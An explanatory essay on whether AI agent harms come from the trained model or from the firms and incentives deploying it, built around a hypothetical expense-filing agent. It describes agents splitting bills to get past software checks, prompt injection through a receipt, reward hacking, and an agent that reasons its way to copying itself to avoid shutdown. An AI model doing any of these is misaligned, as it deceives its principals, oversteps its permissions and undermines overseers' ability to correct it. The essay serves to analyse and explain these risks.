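# Whether AI agency comes from the system or from the contracts and incentives that deploy it

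## The question and the terms it uses

An AI agent is a computer system that chooses its own steps towards a goal instead of following a fixed script. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers and handle paperwork. When an agent does harm that nobody asked for, people disagree about the cause. Some attribute the harm to the trained network inside the agent and what it learned in training. Others attribute it to the company that gave the agent a task and access to its computers, and had a reason to run it without supervision. The answer tends to affect policy, because a government that blames the network will want to regulate training, while one that blames the company will turn to contracts, access and liability.

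*Trustworthy agents in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) gives the example of an employee who returns from a business trip and asks Claude, Anthropic's model, to submit photographed receipts. Claude transcribes each photo, extracts the amount and vendor, categorizes the expense and submits it through the company's software. The software then flags a hotel bill for exceeding the nightly cap. Claude doesn't know the cap, so it asks whether it should fetch the expense policy from the shared drive. If the employee agrees, it reads the policy, adjusts its plan and continues. Anthropic describes this as a loop in which the agent plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts and repeats until it finishes or needs a person.

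Several things could be said to make this agent act, and no claim would be filed if any of them were missing. They include the network that worked out the steps, the software that kept the network running, the expense account the agent could use and the office computers it ran on. They also include the firm, which wanted its claims filed without paying staff to file them.

### The parts of an agent and the people around it

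Anthropic divides an agent into four components. The *model* is the trained network, before any software gives it tools or a task. Training shapes what the model knows and how it tends to behave. The *harness* is the software and instructions around the model that run it in a loop, connect it to tools and set its limits. A firm's harness might include instructions to flag anything over a hundred dollars, or to wait for the employee's confirmation before submitting a claim. *Tools* are the services the model can use, such as email or the expense software. Without them, the model can read a receipt but cannot file it. The *environment* is where the agent runs and whatever it can reach from there. An agent on a corporate laptop inside the company network can reach data that it could not reach from a personal phone.

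Anthropic remarks that most policy discussion centres on the model, although behaviour depends on all four components. Anthropic sells models, so it has some interest in spreading attention to the other three, but an example supports the point independently. Suppose a receipt contains a hidden instruction to forward the employee's inbox to a stranger, an attack that security researchers call prompt injection. The model largely determines whether the agent follows the instruction, but the amount of damage depends on whether anyone connected the agent to the inbox.

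Different parties control these components. The *developer* is the organisation that trains the model. The *deployer* is the person or organisation that puts an AI system to work and decides what it may do, here the firm. These roles can overlap. Anthropic trains Claude and also sells Claude Cowork, the product in its expense example, so it writes part of the harness. Its customers choose which tools to switch on and which actions need approval.

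The *principal* is the party on whose behalf an agent acts. The term comes from law and economics, where an employer is the principal and an employee the agent. Kolt (2026) applies that body of theory to AI agents and finds that they raise its familiar problems of information asymmetry, discretionary authority and loyalty. An agent that handles expense claims raises all three on a small scale. The firm cannot easily see why the agent put a dinner under client entertainment, and it has left that judgement to the agent. Loyalty is even less clear, because the agent works both for the employee who wants the money back and for the firm that set the cap. Kolt warns that the usual remedies (incentives, monitoring and enforcement) might fail with agents that make uninterpretable decisions at great speed and scale.

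*Agency* is the capacity to pursue goals by choosing actions. Part of the dispute is whether a model can have it alone or only in combination with a harness, tools and a principal, and formal definitions differ on this. *Autonomy*, which is easier to define, is how far a system acts without a person directing or approving its steps. The expense agent has little autonomy while the employee confirms every claim and a good deal once the firm turns confirmation off, though the model is the same.

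Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) treats autonomy as a characteristic of a deployment, which the model, the user and the product shape together. The company's usage data give some support to this view. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest uninterrupted stretches of work by Claude Code, its programming agent, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. The growth was smooth across model releases, whereas better models alone should have produced jumps. Users also gave the agent more freedom as they gained experience. New users let it run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. These figures cover one company's product and mostly programming work. They also don't rule out the model as a cause, since users presumably extend their trust because the model keeps doing well.

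*Alignment* means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers and users intend. An expense agent that forged a missing receipt to get an employee's claim approved would be misaligned, even if the employee got the money.

### Cause, responsibility and the point of intervention

Suppose the expense agent fails less visibly. The software rejects the hotel bill. Instead of asking about the cap, the agent splits the bill into two smaller claims, and both go through, leaving false records in the firm's accounts. Nobody told it to do this, but a month earlier the firm had switched off confirmation prompts because employees found them tiresome.

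To test whether something caused an outcome, one changes it and holds the rest fixed. If another model in the same harness would have stopped and asked, the first model's *disposition*, meaning a tendency it carries from one deployment to another, made a difference. If a confirmation step would have caught the split, the firm's decision made a difference too. Both can easily be true, in which case the outcome has no single cause. In a sense the firm even authorised what happened, because it allowed the agent to submit claims and the agent submitted two. *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*, published by Tech Policy Press, traces many failures to this gap between permission, which deployers grant operation by operation, and harm, which appears only in the outcome.

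Who is responsible for the false records is a legal and moral question. A tax authority will hold the firm responsible, whichever component failed, because the accounts are the firm's. The firm might then try to recover its loss from the developer. *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) reports that many scholars doubt whether tort law, the law of compensation for wrongs, can hold developers and deployers liable at all. These scholars think opaque and unpredictable models upset ordinary notions of causation. Herbosch calls this attitude technological exceptionalism. The doubt seems exaggerated for a case like this one, since an employer often has to pay for a clerk's mistakes at work without anyone first establishing what the clerk was thinking.

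The supplier of the expense software may be best placed to prevent a repetition, even though it did not train the model or switch off the confirmation step and owes the tax authority nothing. It could reject two claims for the same room on the same night, which would stop any agent or human employee from claiming twice.

In real cases, too, the best place to fix a problem can differ from where it began. In One Useful Thing's *Agency and Agents*, Ethan Mollick, who writes about AI and work, describes asking two agents to help him with a task, one of which emailed a colleague. He blames himself because he had earlier given the agent permission to send mail, but he proposes designing agents to seek approval before they contact outsiders or spend money. Raghavan and Schneier (2026), in *AIs as Modern Genies*, mention an agent that got someone into a full gym class by working out how to cancel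 other people's reservations. The agent found the method and the customer got the place, but the gym would probably do best to repair its booking software.

Some proposals deliberately tie responsibility to the ability to prevent harm. The think tank interface models its proposal on Britain's Automated Vehicles Act, which moves liability from the person in the car to the manufacturer or software developer once the vehicle reaches a certain level of autonomy. It argues that responsibility for AI agents should likewise pass to developers and others upstream as users lose control, because those parties are best placed to prevent harm. Such a rule spares courts much of the argument about causes, but it requires lawmakers to know who is best placed. In the expense case, that could be a software supplier whom few people would think to blame.

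### The two views

The *model-centred view* holds that dangerous autonomy comes mainly from what training puts into the model. Thousands of firms may deploy the same model, with the same dispositions. If training has rewarded it for getting past obstacles, something like the split hotel bill will happen at many of those firms, in forms that the designers of each local harness did not foresee. The principal's good intentions offer little protection. *Going rogue*, by Häggström, recalls the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment in which people give a machine the innocent goal of making paperclips and it causes a catastrophe by pursuing that goal with relentless competence. The worry grows with capability. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, framed it this way in a November 2026 speech, reported by the Hindustan Times in *‘Significant loss of control’*, when he asked how people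 could keep power forever over entities far more powerful than themselves. A contract or a permission setting seems a weak safeguard against such entities.

The *institution-centred view* holds that dangerous autonomy comes mainly from the contracts, ownership and incentives around the model. A model can file expenses only because somebody connected it to the expense software. Somebody also decided that confirmation took too much staff time, and the firm kept the savings. If the firm switched to a better-behaved model, it and its competitors would still face pressure to remove the next safeguard. Better alignment can leave the harm unchanged or even make it worse. A firm that wanted to save money by rejecting valid claims could use an obedient agent to do it, and no training method that makes agents more faithful to their principals would prevent this.

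*We the Doomers*, a Western University essay for students, makes nearly the same distinction, calling the two sides "techno-centric" and "socio-centric". Its author, an engineer, traces the split to the habits of two disciplines. Computer scientists took an agent's goals as given, usually from a product manager, and worked on how the agent could reach them. Economists always studied an agent together with its principal. The essay places Geoffrey Hinton, the neural-network pioneer who warns of existential danger, in the first tradition and the economist Daron Acemoglu, who writes about the decay of inclusive institutions, in the second. According to the essay, some on the techno-centric side leave the principal out because they expect regulators to fail, a weakness Acemoglu also fears. They would respond by redesigning the agent, while he would strengthen the institutions that should be controlling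 it.

Few writers hold either view without qualification. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists, started close to the institutional view. Their *AI as Normal Technology*, for the Knight First Amendment Institute, presented AI as a tool that people can and should remain in control of. After the events of 2026 they conceded, in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, on their site AI as Normal Technology, that they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. This supports the view that companies are the problem, but it also makes it harder to expect companies to solve it. Narayanan and Kapoor now argue for a middle course, in which extra money for *control*, meaning limits that people impose from outside the AI, will probably do more good than extra money for alignment. That holds only if such limits keep pace with what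 models can do, and much of their disagreement with the model-centred side is about whether the limits will.

### What counts as the system

The word "system" makes it unclear whether the model or the firm is being blamed. An AI system is a model together with its harness and tools, so a missing confirmation step is a defect in the system. It is also the firm's decision, because the deployer configures the harness. Someone who concludes that the system split the hotel bill may be blaming the model's training or the firm's settings, and the dispute is about which of the two is responsible.

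Published sources use "system" in different ways. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, separate a system's "intrinsic" factors (its capabilities and propensities) from "extrinsic" ones (the deployment context, the resources within the system's reach, and its permissions). They define an AI system to include certain prompts and databases as well as the trained network. A line in such a prompt that forbids the agent to submit claims without confirmation would therefore be part of the system, while a permission setting with the same purpose would be outside it. A model can disregard the instruction more easily than it can get past a block. Narayanan and Kapoor write of changing "the AI system itself" when they mean training the model further. Qinghua Lu, a member of the United Nations scientific panel on AI, told the Hindustan Times that safeguards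 must cover "both the AI itself and the system around it", using "system" for what surrounds the AI.

It is safer to say "model" only when referring to the trained network, and to ask who chose each setting in the harness. The remedy a researcher focuses on doesn't necessarily show what they think causes the problem. Stix and colleagues, for example, concentrate on extrinsic factors because current understanding of the intrinsic ones is too limited, but they still regard misalignment as a possible trigger of disaster.

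### Why the dispute sharpened in 2026

The argument was already under way before the summer of 2026, and Fortune (2026) published a warning about "rogue AI agents" in March. In July, hundreds of agents in an OpenAI security test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, without instructions to do so. PBS News reported similar events at other companies, including Anthropic and Meta, in *Artificial intelligence agents going rogue fuel calls for regulation*. Both sides now had real intrusions to explain, and much of the public argument came to use the word "rogue".

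People used "rogue" in two senses. *On the Loose* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026) called the agents rogue because they had acted without any human's knowledge or approval. Oli Buckley, a professor of cybersecurity whom Häggström quotes, resisted the word because the models had not developed an agenda of their own. These statements are compatible, because an agent can act without permission while pursuing a goal that somebody gave it. Häggström accepts most of Buckley's facts but objects to the comfort readers will take from them, since the paperclip maximiser would not be rogue in Buckley's sense either.

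Others objected that the word helps the companies. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, says in the AI Now Institute's *What Really Happened When OpenAI Bots Escaped a Cybersecurity Test* that talk of autonomy and intent lets the company escape responsibility while making its models look powerful. Eryk Salvaggio, in Cybernetic Forests' *Models Don't Go Rogue*, complains that the word hides the people who build and deploy these systems. Petra Molnar, a lawyer and anthropologist, told The Indian Express that companies describe a system as autonomous and surprising when the harm is spectacular, but as a mere tool that some operator misused when the harm is mundane. She calls this "responsibility laundering".

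Her charge is about who is accountable for the harm, and it could be right even if the model-centred account of what caused the harm is also right. Narayanan and Kapoor want companies to be liable for what their agents do, and they say in the same essay that the problem of preventing the next incident is still unsolved.

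## How agency is defined and located

When the expense agent split a rejected hotel bill in two, the actor could have been the model, the model in its harness, or the firm. Which one it was depends partly on what agency is. Some researchers treat agency as a testable property. Others say the result of any such test depends on the boundary the tester chooses. Many sociologists and anthropologists doubt that agency is a property at all and study how people come to treat something as an agent.

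### Agency as a property

The philosopher Daniel Dennett set a standard for agency that is easy to meet. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) recounts his three ways of understanding a system: through its physics, through its design, and through beliefs and desires. He called the third the intentional stance, and roughly, a system is an agent if this stance is the most useful way to understand it. Physics is no practical help with the expense agent, because nobody can follow billions of multiplications by hand. Design helps little more, because training doesn't produce a blueprint. But someone who supposes that the agent is trying to get the hotel bill paid can guess that after a rejection it will ask about the cap, try another category or split the bill.

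*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) proposes a numerical measure of this idea. The method starts from a candidate goal, written as a function that rates outcomes. For each attainable level of success, it constructs a rule for choosing actions that reaches that level and is otherwise as random as possible. The system's score is how accurately the best-fitting rule predicts its behavior. Because some of these rules achieve the goal poorly, a system can score well without being good at achieving it.

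A system can also fit a goal by luck. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe. Someone who judged the rock only by what it does might think it aims to stop the water. The paper therefore defines agents as systems that would adapt their *policy*, the rule by which they choose what to do, if their actions influenced the world differently. The rock would not adapt if someone widened the pipe, whereas a firm that sets its price to maximise profit would change it on learning that customers had become more price-sensitive.

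### The causal test step by step

Kenton and colleagues illustrate their test with a mouse that starts in the middle of three squares and chooses to go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse reaches the square it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left.

The experimenter first lists the variables (the mouse's choice, its position, and whether it gets the cheese) and pairs each with a *mechanism*, the rule that determines it. The mechanism for the choice is the mouse's policy, the mechanism for the position is the slipperiness of the ice, and the mechanism for getting the cheese is the odds of finding it on each side.

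The next step is to change one mechanism, hold the others fixed and see whether the policy responds. At the start, going right yields the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and going left yields it with probability 0.30. If the experimenter puts the cheese on the right only a tenth of the time, the two figures swap, and a mouse that knows this will go left. It will also go left if the odds of the cheese being on the right stay the same but the ice becomes so slippery that the mouse usually slides the wrong way. The mouse needs a way to learn about the change, such as many repeated trials, because otherwise a failure to adapt would show only that it didn't know about the change.

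The experimenter then separates ends from means by cutting causal links. If its position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, a mouse that wants only cheese will stop responding to changes in the ice, which shows that it cared about its position as a means. Its response to the odds of getting the cheese doesn't depend on any later effect, so the cheese is the goal.

A last check removes the effects of the mouse's choice, for example by putting the mouse in a cart that moves regardless of what it chooses. Its policy should then stop tracking the cheese. If it doesn't, something other than the pursuit of cheese must explain the connection. A variable that passes these checks counts as a decision, and the procedure assigns decisions and goals connected in this way to the same agent.

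Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure recovers the right description if, among other assumptions, agents always respond optimally and the experimenter can set every mechanism at will. No firm or language model meets these assumptions. The procedure also wrongly merges two agents with exactly the same goal, such as a person and a robot assistant, into one, so it might not distinguish a perfectly aligned expense agent from its principal.

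In a LessWrong discussion of *Discovering agents*, one commenter objected that the paper's test presupposes an answer to the hard question of what counts as a policy in a physical system, and asked whether a spinal reflex does. A co-author replied that the reflex would be different if humans had evolved in a different world, so it inherits its agency from evolution. The co-author also conceded that no algorithm can yet list all the agents in an environment, but said the test is useful because knowing which experiment would settle whether something is an agent brings clarity.

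### A model, a harness and a firm

Suppose the supplier changes the expense software so that splitting a bill, which used to get it paid, now triggers a fraud inquiry because there are two claims for the same night. The test of agency is whether each candidate would adapt to the change.

The model alone does not seem to count as an agent, because its weights stay fixed after training. Kenton and colleagues compare it to a thermostat after someone has rewired its heater to cool the room. The thermostat keeps working as before, but its designers would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring. Kenton and colleagues conclude that a policy learned through reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a high score, is in general not an agent once it is frozen. They do count the training process as an agent, because it would have produced a different policy if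 the policy's actions had different effects.

That verdict suits a game-playing network better than a language model. *Agency from a causal perspective*, a later essay by MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the paper, points out that a language model can be taught through its prompt. If a user tells a capable model that duplicate claims now trigger an inquiry, it will probably write a different plan, even though its weights haven't changed. Kenton and colleagues count humans as agents partly because a person who is told about a change can be expected to act differently. Denying a model the same credit when it responds the same way would be inconsistent. But a model with no harness cannot find out about the new rule on its own, so it passes the test only when someone tells it about the rule.

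Researchers can also change a model's beliefs without using the prompt. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) describes doing this by further training the model on synthetic documents about what its grader rewards. The documents set the grader's preferences against those of others, to test which the model follows. If they said only that the grader prefers a certain style of code, a model that adopted the style might be trying to please the grader or might think the user wants it too. The method resembles the mouse experiment, except that it changes the model's beliefs instead of the world. However, the further training also alters the network, so the model that adapts is not quite the model under investigation.

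With a harness, the system passes the test more easily, because the agent can submit its two claims, receive the fraud warning and try something else without being told to. The step that separates ends from means also applies here. If the agent knows that the firm pays every hotel bill whatever the software displays, but still tries to turn a red warning green, it is pursuing the green display as an end. If it stops, the display was only a means to getting the employee's money back. Adapting mid-task fits poorly with the formal theory, which assumes that a policy stays fixed within one episode. Roman Leventov, a commenter in the LessWrong discussion, called that assumption dangerous for agents that can reflect, since a single event can lead them to switch policy.

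*Context Engineering* (2026) identifies the agent with the software surrounding the model. The model is then a component that a company can swap while the agent persists, along with its tools, memory and policies. This is a fair description of a product, since a firm may keep its "expense agent" through several changes of model. But the agent's behaviour may change with the model. A weak model in the same software might read a fraud warning and resubmit the same two claims indefinitely. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) seems more accurate in treating the surrounding software as necessary but not sufficient, because competent pursuit of a goal also depends on the model's capability.

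The firm also passes. If the tax authority began fining companies for duplicate claims, the firm would probably switch confirmation prompts back on, and it would have adapted in much the same way if clerks handled every receipt. Chai and Railton (2026), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, likewise allow that an organised group of agents can itself be an agent.

So the firm, the model with its harness, and the training process all pass the test, and the model alone passes to some extent. A pass at one level doesn't rule out a pass at another. Kenton and colleagues find the same in a common design for learning programs, in which a "critic" estimates the reward each action will bring and an "actor" uses those estimates to choose actions. They find two agents with different goals when they analyse the program in detail, but only one when they analyse it more coarsely. Someone who treats only the critic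 as an agent will wrongly conclude that the program is not trying to influence its surroundings. Studying only the firm or only its AI risks the same kind of mistake.

Agency also comes in degrees, which a yes-or-no answer hides. Chai and Railton instead profile a system on seven capacities, including planning, learning and acting without outside control. A robot vacuum cleaner scores low on these but still counts as an agent. They add that people still set most of the final goals of AI systems, while the systems choose the intermediate ones. In *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, Boddy and Joseph (2025) propose to measure three dimensions of agency from a model's internal activity and adjust them with "agency sliders". The dimensions are how rigidly a system holds its preferences, how far it proceeds without asking, and how persistently it pursues a goal past obstacles. Boddy and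 Joseph have not yet tested the idea.

None of these measures would satisfy the stricter definition in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026), which reserves the word "agency" for behaviour driven by the system's own objective. If experimenters give a model a goal that calls for deception and it deceives, their instruction is enough to explain the result, whether or not the model has a goal of its own. According to the paper, no known deception experiment avoids this problem. The causal test can show that the expense agent pursues payment, but not whether that goal came from training or from the employee who asked for the money.

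### Agency relative to a boundary

Abel and colleagues think agency is hard to locate in any system because it can be measured only relative to a set of choices, which they call a *reference frame*. They start from a standard definition in which an agent has a boundary that separates it from its surroundings, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to pursue that goal. They argue that checking any of these four conditions requires first making a choice that the system itself does not determine.

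This is easiest to see with the boundary. The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick, which can count as part of the person or part of the world, depending on the activity. The boundary of the expense agent could enclose only the trained network, the network and its harness, or the whole firm. The choice affects what seems to start the action. If the boundary encloses only the network, every output is a response to text from outside. If it also encloses the harness, that text comes from inside, and each step triggers the next. If it encloses the whole firm, the process began when the firm decided to automate its claims.

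Goals are harder still, because any behaviour fits some goal. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees looks like a device whose goal is to keep the room at 20 degrees. The same problem appears formally in research on inferring goals from behaviour, where a goal under which every outcome is equally good is consistent with anything a system does. Excluding such goals requires a further principle, such as a preference for simple goals or Dennett's appeal to usefulness. The last condition, adaptation, depends on which changes count. A fixed rule that gives different outputs for different inputs, such as the frozen expense model, is adaptive if any change of output counts, but not if the rule itself has to change.

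Kenton and colleagues accept that the result of their test depends on which variables the analyst includes. In their example, a designer draws a blueprint, someone builds a thermometer from it, and the thermometer reads correctly or not. If an analyst includes all three variables, the test labels the blueprint as a decision and the correct reading as its goal. The test labels the thermometer as the decision if the blueprint is left out, and as the goal if the reading is left out. Similarly, an analyst whose diagram omits the firm's choice to drop confirmation prompts may find only a decision by the AI, while one who omits the agent's individual steps may find only a decision by the firm, and both diagrams could be accurate about the variables they include.

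Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, go further and argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. This seems too strong if it means that no answer is better than another. Speed is also relative to a frame, but the police can measure it because everyone agrees to use the road as the reference. Similarly, once analysts have fixed the variables, whether a system adapts is a matter of fact. Abel and colleagues leave open how to choose a frame, and their argument is philosophical, without a formal proof. Kenton and colleagues advise picking variables that one cares about and knows how to measure and change. For a dispute about preventing harm, that favours a diagram that includes both the model and the permissions, since somebody can change each of them.

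### Agency as something people attribute

In *Agents Without Agency*, Timaite and Castelle (2025) reject the search for the right boundary. Drawing on sociology and linguistic anthropology, they argue that people attribute agency to one another in particular situations, and that doing so is inseparable from holding someone to account. Agency, on this view, is not a quantity inside an individual. In some languages the grammar marks who counts as the active party, so an anthropologist can observe these attributions directly. In one experiment the paper cites, some people came away regarding the chatbot as an agent and others did not.

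Timaite and Castelle compare six definitions of an agent from the 1990s against a list of social and practical elements to show what AI research leaves out. All six include control over behaviour and the ability to design it for a purpose. Only Cristiano Castelfranchi's includes the anticipation of other people's reactions or any notion of obligation. None includes being open to praise and blame, or having a right to act. Timaite and Castelle chose the six as typical examples, so the comparison illustrates a habit of the field but doesn't measure how common it is.

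From this, Timaite and Castelle argue that once the public believes models are agents, companies can shift blame onto "opaque neural network architectures". Khlaaf and Molnar make a similar political criticism of talk about autonomy. Timaite and Castelle also warn of "agency washing", in which corporations escape liability because their product has legal personhood, though they think lawmakers are unlikely to grant it soon. They want regulators to license AI agents, so that society decides which ones may act and who is responsible for them. They cite California, which has both granted and revoked permission for driverless cars.

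The motive identified by the charge is plausible, but it is less certain that the tactic works. Timaite and Castelle themselves cite research suggesting that when a robot causes harm, people become more likely to look for a human to hold accountable. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) opens with two American teenagers who died by suicide after becoming dependent on chatbots. Their families blame the chatbots, but the lawsuits are against the companies that made them. People can evidently see a machine as the cause of harm and still try to hold its maker accountable.

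One reply to the claim that agency lies only in attribution is that different models can behave differently under the same conditions. Suppose a firm runs two models in the same harness without telling its staff which is which, and one splits bills far more often than the other. The firm's incentives and how people talk about the models are the same in both cases, so neither can explain the difference. Experiments of this kind find measurable differences between models.

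This shows that models have dispositions, but not that they should be called agents. Two brands of brake pad can also fail at different rates in identical cars, and we don't call brake pads agents. Timaite and Castelle could accept every such measurement and still insist that accountability is a separate matter for people to settle, and they seem right about that. But a firm choosing between the two models needs to know which one splits more bills, whether or not it calls them agents.

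### When two causes interact

Even good measurements of this kind are easy to misread. Suppose a firm records the share of tasks that end in harm under four arrangements, which pair a careful or careless model with narrow or broad permissions.

| | Narrow permissions | Broad permissions |
|---|---|---|
| Careful model | 0.1% | 1% |
| Careless model | 1% | 20% |

The firm starts with a careless model and broad permissions, and 20% of tasks end in harm. Switching to a careful model lowers the rate to 1%, a fall of 19 percentage points. Keeping the careless model but narrowing its permissions has the same effect. Making both changes lowers the rate by only 19.9 points, not 38, so the two 19-point falls can't be treated as the separate contributions of the model and the permissions.

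The sum of the two repairs' effects is too large because most of the harm requires both faults. Compared with the safest arrangement, carelessness alone adds 0.9 points of harm, and so do broad permissions alone. Together they add 19.9, so 18.1 points arise only when a careless model has broad permissions. Fixing either fault removes those 18.1 points as well as the 0.9 that fault adds alone, so the sum counts the 18.1 twice.

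The contributions can be made to add up by using the Shapley value, which the economist Lloyd Shapley devised for dividing the gains from cooperation. It averages what each factor adds over every order in which the factors could be introduced. Here the two factors are a careless model and broader permissions. Whichever is introduced first adds 0.9 points, and the other then adds 19. Each factor therefore gets (0.9 + 19) / 2 = 9.95 points, and the two shares sum to 19.9.

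This is a fair way to divide a total, but it doesn't show the firm what to fix, because no available action removes 9.95 points. Whichever repair comes first removes 19 points, and the second removes 0.9. In 10,000 tasks, the first repair cuts the number of harmful ones from 2,000 to 100, and the second cuts it to 10. Since the two repairs work equally well as a first step, the choice depends on things the table doesn't include, such as what each repair costs and who can make it. A developer that improves the model may protect thousands of firms at once, but a firm that cannot get a better model can still narrow its permissions immediately.

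The same table can support both sides of the dispute. Swapping models makes a difference of 19 points under broad permissions but only 0.9 points under narrow ones, so a researcher who tests only narrow permissions may conclude that the model hardly matters. Both experiments are sound, but each result applies only to the permissions tested.

Repairs can also fail. Suppose each one silently fails a tenth of the time, independently of the other. A firm with one repair then faces an average harm rate of 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 20% = 2.9%, while a firm with both faces about 0.46%. The second repair lowers the average by about 2.4 percentage points, compared with the 0.9 points it would if repairs never failed, because it also limits harm when the first repair fails.

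In the table, the model and the permissions are separate choices, but a firm may loosen the permissions as it comes to trust the model, as Anthropic's experienced users did. Suppose a cautious firm has a careless model with narrow permissions, and a harm rate of 1%. If it buys the careful model, is pleased with the results and broadens the permissions to save staff time, its harm rate will still be 1%.

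## Whether training gives models goals of their own

The calculation in that example was based on the assumption that the firm's model was careless. The model-centred view offers an explanation for the carelessness. On this view, training strengthens whatever earned a high score, and it can give the model a different goal from the one the developer intended. The view also holds that a capable system with almost any lasting goal has reasons to resist correction. Experiments now give considerable support to the claims about training, but the claim about resistance rests mainly on argument and depends on conditions that a given model may not meet.

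### How a high score changes a model

Bhatia and Banerjee (2026), in *Watch a Brain Learn*, explain reinforcement learning with a simulated creature that has four neurons, two for its eyes and two for its flippers. Three numbers determine its wiring, and the program changes them slightly at random before each trial. If the creature finds more light than on earlier trials, the program shifts the wiring in the direction of that change. If it finds less, the program shifts the wiring the other way, so the creature can learn to steer without being shown how.

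A language model has billions of such numbers, but the principle is similar. The developer sets a task and the model attempts it many times. A *grader*, usually a program, scores the attempts, and the training software adjusts the network to make the higher-scoring ones more likely. The adjustment strengthens everything that tended to accompany high scores, whether or not the developer wanted it.

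Suppose a developer trains an expense agent on practice claims, and the grader checks only whether the software accepts them. In 100 attempts, the agent splits the bill 20 times, and the software accepts 15 of those claims and 40 of the other 80. If training repeats each kind of attempt in proportion to its number of accepted claims, splitting will rise from 20% of attempts to 27% (15 of 55) in the next round.

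Biologists describe such changes with the Price equation, which gives the change in a trait's average as the covariance between the trait and success, divided by average success. In the expense example, the covariance is 0.15 − 0.55 × 0.20 = 0.04, and dividing by 0.55 gives a rise of about 7 percentage points, as before. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies the equation to reinforcement learning. Its simplest experiment trains a table of action probabilities and rewards the hidden quality of each action. A second trait that correlates with quality but has no effect on the reward still rises when the correlation is positive and falls when it is negative.

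Training cannot strengthen a trait that never appears in a model's actions, however useful the trait would be. It could not make bill-splitting more common in a model that never tried it, for example, so much depends on the habits a model already has when reinforcement learning begins. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, likewise separates how strongly selection favours a pattern of thought from how likely the pattern was beforehand.

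### When the learned goal is the wrong one

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites the example of a game-playing program rewarded for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the program learned to run right instead of looking for the coin. Because running right always led to the coin during training, no score could reveal the mistake until somebody moved the coin.

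The same can happen whenever two goals lead to the same actions on every training task. Both earn the same score, so which one the network acquires depends on other things, such as the order of training and what is easiest to learn. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents on over 100 different sequences of tasks and observed them in more than 250 unfamiliar environments. They found that salient features helped determine how the agents generalised.

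A developer who knows about the coin can fix the problem by putting it somewhere else in half the levels. This doesn't work against a model that has learned to pursue the score itself, because it works out what the grader checks and supplies that, wherever the coin is. Where the grader makes mistakes, such a model will score better than an honest one. On the practice claims above, a model that aims at accurate accounts scores lower than one that aims at acceptance.

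Researchers call a model's general interest in what graders want *reward-seeking*. *Reward hacking* means cheating to get a high score, and a model can do it without reward-seeking if it has learned only one narrow cheat, such as marking difficult software tests to be skipped. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* treats reward-seeking as one of a group of motives to perform well in training and evaluations. It lists habits of current AIs that fit this description, including writing the expected test answers directly into code and playing down problems. Redwood's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that such motives are far from certain to arise, because under some training techniques, models with well-meaning motives score nearly as well.

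### From a lasting goal to resisting correction

A wrong goal might be no worse than a software bug if people could always correct it. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known reason to doubt that people could. They argued that systems with very different final goals would adopt the same intermediate goals, an idea now called *instrumental convergence*. Clark's *Instrumental Convergence and Machine Morality, in Washington and Silicon Valley* lists these intermediate goals as staying powered on, keeping the final goal from being changed, acquiring resources and improving the system's own capabilities.

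An agent can have reason to avoid being shut down even if it doesn't fear death. Imagine an expense agent with the lasting goal of getting as many claims approved as it can. It expects to get 100 approved a day for ten years, or 365,000 in all, but the firm plans to shut it down on Friday and go back to rejecting most claims by hand. Copying itself to another server would take a day's work and have a 1% chance of keeping it running. On average, the attempt would gain 3,650 approvals and lose 100, so it would serve the agent's goal. More computing power would also help it get more claims approved. An engineer who changed the agent's goal would be as much of an obstacle as one who switched it off, because either way the agent would stop working towards the original goal.

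The conclusion changes if the agent's only aim is to file one hotel bill, because running for another ten years after filing it would not further that aim. It also changes if the firm plans to replace the agent with one that will get more claims approved, because the replacement would better serve the original goal.

The argument therefore applies only if the system has a goal that outlasts the task and that more time or resources would help it achieve. Correction must threaten that goal, and the system must foresee this and have a way to resist that is worth its downsides and the risk of discovery. The gain from resisting must also outweigh anything else the system values that counts against it, such as a rule about deferring to people. "Almost any goal" means almost any open-ended goal of this kind, and even then the argument shows only that the system has a reason to resist, which other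 reasons might defeat.

### Models that side with the grader

If training can give a model a goal that it carries from task to task, getting a high score is a plausible one. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, the full paper by Højmark's team at Apollo Research and OpenAI, tests for this goal using synthetic documents about what graders prefer. One copy of a model learned from the documents that the grader preferred one thing and another authority preferred the opposite, while a second copy learned the reverse. The other authorities were users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law, which was included as a control that should matter little.

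The researchers first tried the method on models they had trained to please a known authority. It usually identified the right authority. The exception was a model trained to please users, which still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four sets of tasks, perhaps because the original model already leaned that way.

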